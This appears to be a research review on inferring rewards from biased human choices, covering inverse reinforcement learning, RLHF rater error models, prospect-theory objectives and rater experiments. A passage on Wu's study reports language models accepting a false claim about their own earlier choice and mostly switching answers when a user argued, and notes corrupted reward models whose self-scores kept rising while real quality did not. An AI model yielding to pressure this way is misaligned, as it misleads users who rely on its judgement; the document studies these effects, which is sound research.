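Assuming noisy rationality when people had a different bias damaged inference far more than the biases themselves did. The observer's estimate could even score worse than the prior, because log loss heavily penalises confidence in a wrong answer. For example, if all 64 candidate rewards start out equally likely, each has a probability of 1.6%. An observer who gives the true reward only 0.1% after seeing the behaviour has a higher log loss than one who kept the prior.

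For example, suppose a short-sighted person can see only four steps ahead and heads for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A noisily rational person would do this only if the nearby reward were worth almost as much as the distant one, so an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that it is. Seeing more of this behaviour makes the observer more confident in the mistaken conclusion.

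The observer didn't need an exact model to avoid this. In many cases, it made much better inferences when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. For short-sightedness, even a slightly different type was good enough. The observer did better by assuming that people gave future rewards too little weight when they actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and vice versa.

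This is encouraging for an engineer who has only a rough model of probability weighting, such as weights estimated from a different group of people. But Chan and colleagues knew which type of bias to assume because they had programmed it. Real people probably have several biases, and a learned model might miss the most important one. Chan and colleagues attribute the limited benefit in Shah and colleagues' study to unreliable learned planners, and present their own results as an upper limit on what better models could achieve. Reaching that limit would require learning the bias as accurately as they specified it.

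### Recent experiments with people

Studies from 2025 and 2026 include more real behaviour but rarely a known reward to compare with the inferred one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from the behaviour of 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people plan over the whole future. The paper's alternative blends several planners that look different distances ahead, and changes the blend depending on the situation.

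The new model predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions, up from 55%, and 72% of the drivers' actions, up from 63%. The inferred rewards changed much less. They correlated with the standard method's rewards at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, almost as closely as two runs of the new method correlated with each other (about 0.80 and 0.87). This is unsurprising because Kim and colleagues fitted the changing blend only after learning the reward. A network that imitated the participants without inferring any reward predicted their actions best, at 69% and 79%.

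The experimenters set the scoring rules in both games, but the paper mainly compares the inferred rewards with each other rather than with those rules. It shows that a more human-like planner predicts people better, but leaves open whether such a planner more accurately infers what they wanted.

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, used simulated choosers to test whether models that predict choices well also respond correctly when rewards change. In one task, choosers repeatedly picked one of four options whose payouts drifted over time. Xie trained several networks on these choices, including Llama 3.1 70B, the language model Centaur is built on. He then kept each chooser's past choices but replaced the payouts with another chooser's, and compared the networks' new predictions with those of the rule that had generated the choices.

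When payouts alone drove the choices, Llama predicted them almost as well as the true rule did. It typically gave the actual choice a probability of 68%, compared with 70% for the true rule. After the payouts were swapped, the true rule's figure fell to 9% because the choices no longer made sense given the payouts. Llama's fell only to 56% because it had learned to rely largely on past choices, which already reflected the original payouts. At some settings, the networks predicted choices better than a simple learning formula but responded less accurately to the swap, although the ranking was different in a second task.

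The model is given these payouts, whereas in value learning the reward is hidden and must be inferred. But inferring a reward also requires a model to predict how choices would differ if the rewards were different. Xie's results are a modern counterpart to the gridworld result, with a network that predicts well for reasons that don't carry over when the reward changes.

Other researchers reverse the problem by fixing the reward and inferring the bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook ice, traffic cones or parked cars to different degrees. Their program used the drivers' routes to estimate how strongly each driver tended to overlook each kind of object. It did best for traffic cones, which carried only a small penalty if hit. A tendency to overlook parked cars was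 harder to detect, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually attended to them anyway. If real people behave this way, the biases with the most serious consequences may be among the hardest to learn from ordinary behaviour.

Researchers can also change people's behaviour to suit the model. Chan and colleagues suggested training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that their actions reveal more. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested a related idea with real people, who compared pairs of short routes in a driving game. The experimenters set the rewards, such as 50 points for reaching the goal and minus 1 for each move. They trained some participants to prefer the route that collected more points, and others to prefer the route with better decisions. The training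 brought participants' answers close to the intended rule. In a follow-up experiment, participants had to apply their training to a new game, and their answers did not follow one of the rules, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

None of these experiments infers rewards through a model fitted to human gambles, and nobody seems to have published one that does. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites earlier studies that come closer, which used people's behaviour on tasks with known rewards to estimate β or people's beliefs about the effects of their actions. In a fairly simple version of the missing experiment, researchers could privately tell each participant how many dollars a red, blue or green token is worth to them, then have them choose between gambles that pay in tokens. An observer who saw only the choices would estimate the token values using each of noisy rationality, prospect theory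 and the mixture of theories. Comparing the estimates with the assigned values would show which model recovers rewards best, at least for monetary rewards.

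## Would such a model improve learning from ratings of AI answers?

Companies that build chatbots already infer rewards from human choices on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they think is better. The company trains a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these picks by giving each prompt and answer a score. It then trains its chatbot to give answers that score highly.

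The usual observation model is the Bradley–Terry formula, which is noisy rationality for two options with β set to 1, so the log-odds of picking an answer equal its lead in score. Training lowers the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives each pick. This penalty is 0.31 if the picked answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if one point lower. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that each rater has a fixed utility for every answer, that random noise from a particular distribution is added to each utility, and that the rater picks the answer with the higher total.

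Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that developers typically treat one rating per pair as enough. That leaves no choice share to fit, unlike in choices13k, and the reward model has to combine evidence from thousands of different prompts.

### What carries over from gambles

One of Wu's comparisons asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. One answer explained the connection with the planet Venus. The other said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. A rater has to read both answers, may need to know some astronomy, and usually earns the same whichever they pick. Participants in choices13k saw a few payoffs and probabilities, and their choices affected their bonus. A network trained on those gambles can't take written answers as input, so an engineer can reuse some of its ideas but not its fitted parameters.

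One such idea is that noise varies with difficulty. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, much as people contradict themselves more when two gambles are hard to compare. It estimates that 3.58% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer and 38.97% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, both human-rated datasets. Such estimates are very uncertain. Wu cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF, and infers 10–15% noise. But 63% agreement would mean an error rate of 37% if the researchers were always right, or about 25% if both groups erred independently and equally often. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in taste.

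*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and noise that changes from session to session. Several methods focus on raters, giving each a separate β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, objects that each rater's β is the same in every context. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) supports the objection with two datasets in which demographic and psychological traits hardly helped predict how inconsistent a rater would be.

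*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) therefore lets β depend on the context and learns it together with the reward. But with a single prompt, as with a single pair of gambles, we can't tell from the picks whether a high β or a large score gap produced them.

Bored raters of AI answers can also guess, by clicking on one answer without reading either. Their choices can depend on context too, but Bradley–Terry can't represent this, because it gives an answer the same score whatever it is compared with. It also can't represent some patterns that look like context dependence but come from pooling raters. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each answer had one score,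 the log-odds of these three preferences would add up to zero, but they add up to 3 × ln 2, or 2.08. A Bradley–Terry reward model fits these ratings best by scoring all three answers equally.

The cycle in this example comes from disagreement between people, none of whom made a mistake, so an engineer would be wrong to correct it as an error. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model with a more detailed representation of the answers can expose more such cycles, while a less detailed one misses real differences between answers. In their experiments, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best.

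Probability weighting and loss aversion over money have no clear counterpart in ratings of AI answers. A rater may doubt a claim about Venus, but nobody has given them a probability to overweight. They may also mind a false sentence more than they value a helpful one, which resembles loss aversion. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated their factor of 2.25 from students' answers about money, so it doesn't measure how raters weigh sentences. Minding falsehoods more may also be a sensible preference that a chatbot should respect.

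### Error models for ratings

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, learn an error model from the ratings themselves. They assume that people form preferences according to Bradley–Terry, and that distraction or something else external then flips some of the labels:

P(A picked) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the Bradley–Terry probability and ε is the probability of a flip. Someone who guesses in a fraction g of comparisons flips half of those, so the guessing rate that Thomas and colleagues fitted to choices13k would correspond to an ε of 13.8%. Xu and colleagues let ε vary between comparisons, using a small formula to predict it from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between their scores. If ε reaches 0.5, the comparison has no effect, and above 0.5 it counts in favour of the answer the rater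 rejected.

They report better accuracy on noisy data than a standard method that ignores flips, but their theoretical guarantee requires an accurate estimate of ε, which is hard to get. If 60% of raters pick A, then p could be 0.60 with no flips, or 0.90 with flips in 37.5% of cases. The formula also uses the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer, so it can't represent a general tendency to favour longer answers, a kind of bias that more data won't average out.

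Horter and colleagues address biases that do have a direction. They keep Bradley–Terry but give every rating its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the pick. The threshold θ is the value of D at which a rating loses half its weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls as D rises. In the main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so a rating with a D of 0.3 got a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 got a β of 0.05.

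The language model evaluates both the situation and the answer the rater picked. For example, people who read that Linda is outspoken and studied philosophy often think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. A rater who avoids this error keeps nearly full weight. Including the rater's answer mattered, because on a small dataset, a β based on the situation alone did no better than a fixed β.

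Horter and colleagues simulated the raters in these tests. They took questions designed to elicit 29 biases, paired the least biased answer to each with the most biased one, and labelled the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. Without training on these labels, a language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. Training on them raised this to 67.6% with a variable β and lowered it to about 1.7% with a fixed β, whichever value they chose. When the labels favoured each answer equally often, the figures were 82.7% with a variable β and 47.9% with a fixed one.

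Every fixed β failed, as the cereal example would suggest, since assuming a noisier shopper didn't reverse the wrong conclusion there either. The success of the variable β depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the variable β produced a share of unbiased answers over 80 percentage points higher than a fixed β did. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

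This method weights ratings rather than describing how people choose, so it isn't strictly an observation model. Suppose the unbiased answer is worth two points more, and β is 0.95 if the rater picks it and 0.05 if the rater picks the biased one. The formula then gives the two picks probabilities of 0.87 and 0.48, which add up to more than one. The method also almost discards the ratings that the judge marks as unreliable. A model of the bias itself could learn from biased picks too, as the observer who knew the size of the shelf effect did. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it for biases that psychologists have documented over many years, but that defense doesn't cover most of what raters disagree about.

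### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They objected in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. One person who had picked an explanation about Venus praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information".

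In 69 cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally picked, so they retained some memory of their real choice. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and most of the rest were too vague to attribute to either. A normal rating platform would also have recorded the original click. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are meaningless, but it does suggest that asking raters to explain their picks is a poor way to catch errors.

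Replacing the raters with language models brings other problems. Wu falsely told fifteen models that they had picked the other answer, and nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time. When their first reply had contained only a choice without reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim much more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When the user argued for the other answer instead, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time.

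Wu then swapped labels at random in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters, while halving it for a model with 2 billion took 32.6%. Accuracy on new comparisons barely changed, and swapping 30% of the labels lowered it by only 4.5 percentage points for the smaller model.

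Part of the lost gap is harmless, because random swaps pull all the log-odds towards zero but don't change which answer most raters prefer if they affect fewer than half of the labels. The rest matters. Wu had the corrupted reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers, and used an uncorrupted one to score their choices. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

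Which labels were wrong also mattered a lot. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. An error model with a single flip rate for all comparisons would treat these two cases alike.

A fixed error model also assumes that raters have a preference before they answer and that errors distort the answer they give. Wu argues that people partly construct their preferences while answering, influenced by wording and layout. If so, an error rate fitted to one rating page may be wrong for another, just as noise fitted in a laboratory was wrong for online workers. The swap experiment doesn't measure this effect, because everyone used the same page. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide more direct evidence, since training raters changed which routes they preferred.

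### Prospect theory as a training objective

An earlier attempt to bring prospect theory into this field did not try to correct the ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, trained language models on single answers marked as good or bad. An answer's score r is the logarithm of how much likelier the model in training is to give that answer than the original model was. The values are

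v(good answer) = λ₁ / (1 + exp(−s × (r − z)))

v(bad answer) = λ₂ / (1 + exp(−s × (z − r)))

where z is a reference point based on the model's typical score, s controls the curvature, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of good and bad answers. As in prospect theory, value depends on the distance from a reference point, and each further step away from it matters less. Training maximises the total value.

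KTO builds a human bias into its objective, so it trains the language model to optimize for distorted values. To correct for the bias, an engineer would use prospect theory to infer the undistorted values from the ratings and then optimize for those, as Bleichrodt and colleagues did for clients.

Little of prospect theory remained, however. Ethayarajh and colleagues dropped probability weighting because people never see the probabilities of a chatbot's possible answers. The default settings have no loss aversion, and the reverse, giving good answers somewhat more weight than bad ones, usually worked better. They also write that the value function for gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text.

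KTO nonetheless matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One explanation in the KTO paper doesn't depend on human psychology. Because the curve is flat at both ends, answers with extreme scores hardly affect training, and these include many mislabelled examples as well as some that are merely difficult.

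In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) later put probability weighting back, assuming that it has the same shape for text as for money. They modified three training methods, including DPO and KTO, and trained them on answers collected in advance. The modified versions did as well as versions that generate fresh answers during training. Without the modifications, training on fresh answers gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. But most of the improvement came from regularly updating the reference model, the earlier copy used to measure progress in training. The rest came from limiting how far each word's probability could move, which is the step they derive from probability weighting. The method also helped with mathematics problems, where a program rather than a rater checks the answers. The gains are therefore weak evidence about how people perceive a chatbot's answers.

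### Better data or a better error model?

A developer can also keep the plain Bradley–Terry formula and reduce errors in the ratings themselves. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters follow guidelines written for each comparison, look up facts with a search engine and use a language model to run code. Language models then labelled many more pairs, using the human labels as examples. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained with the plain formula on 26 million selected pairs, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Among older reward models built on one base model, the variants with altered formulas all did worse on average than the plain version, though Liu, Zeng and colleagues warn that this may not hold for other base models.

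Selecting data also involves an error model, because it requires deciding which labels to distrust. The largest stage of the Skywork project used reward models and language models for this, so a bias they shared with the raters could remain in the data. Better data seem more useful than a learned error model when raters can check the facts, since a rater who has looked up Venus needs no correction. A learned error model is more useful for old ratings that can't be collected again, and for biases that even careful raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

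A fair comparison would give both approaches the same base model, the same raw comparisons and the same budget, because fact-checking costs money that could pay for more ratings. Real raters would work at their normal speed, while a second group judged the same pairs slowly, with sources and tools. Researchers would fit the error model to some raters and topics and test it on others. They would also need a control that uses a simple rule, such as how quickly the rater answered, to discard as many ratings as the error model gives less weight. Without this control, they could mistake the benefit of filtering for a benefit of modelling human error.

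A better main score would be how highly the careful group rates the answers that each reward model selects, with close comparisons reported separately. Agreement with ordinary ratings would be the wrong main score because it rewards a model for reproducing the raters' mistakes, and it barely reflected the damage in Wu's experiment. For matters of taste, even careful raters can't supply a right answer, so researchers could pay people to judge by an assigned rule, such as counting clarity twice as much as detail, and check which method recovers the two weights.
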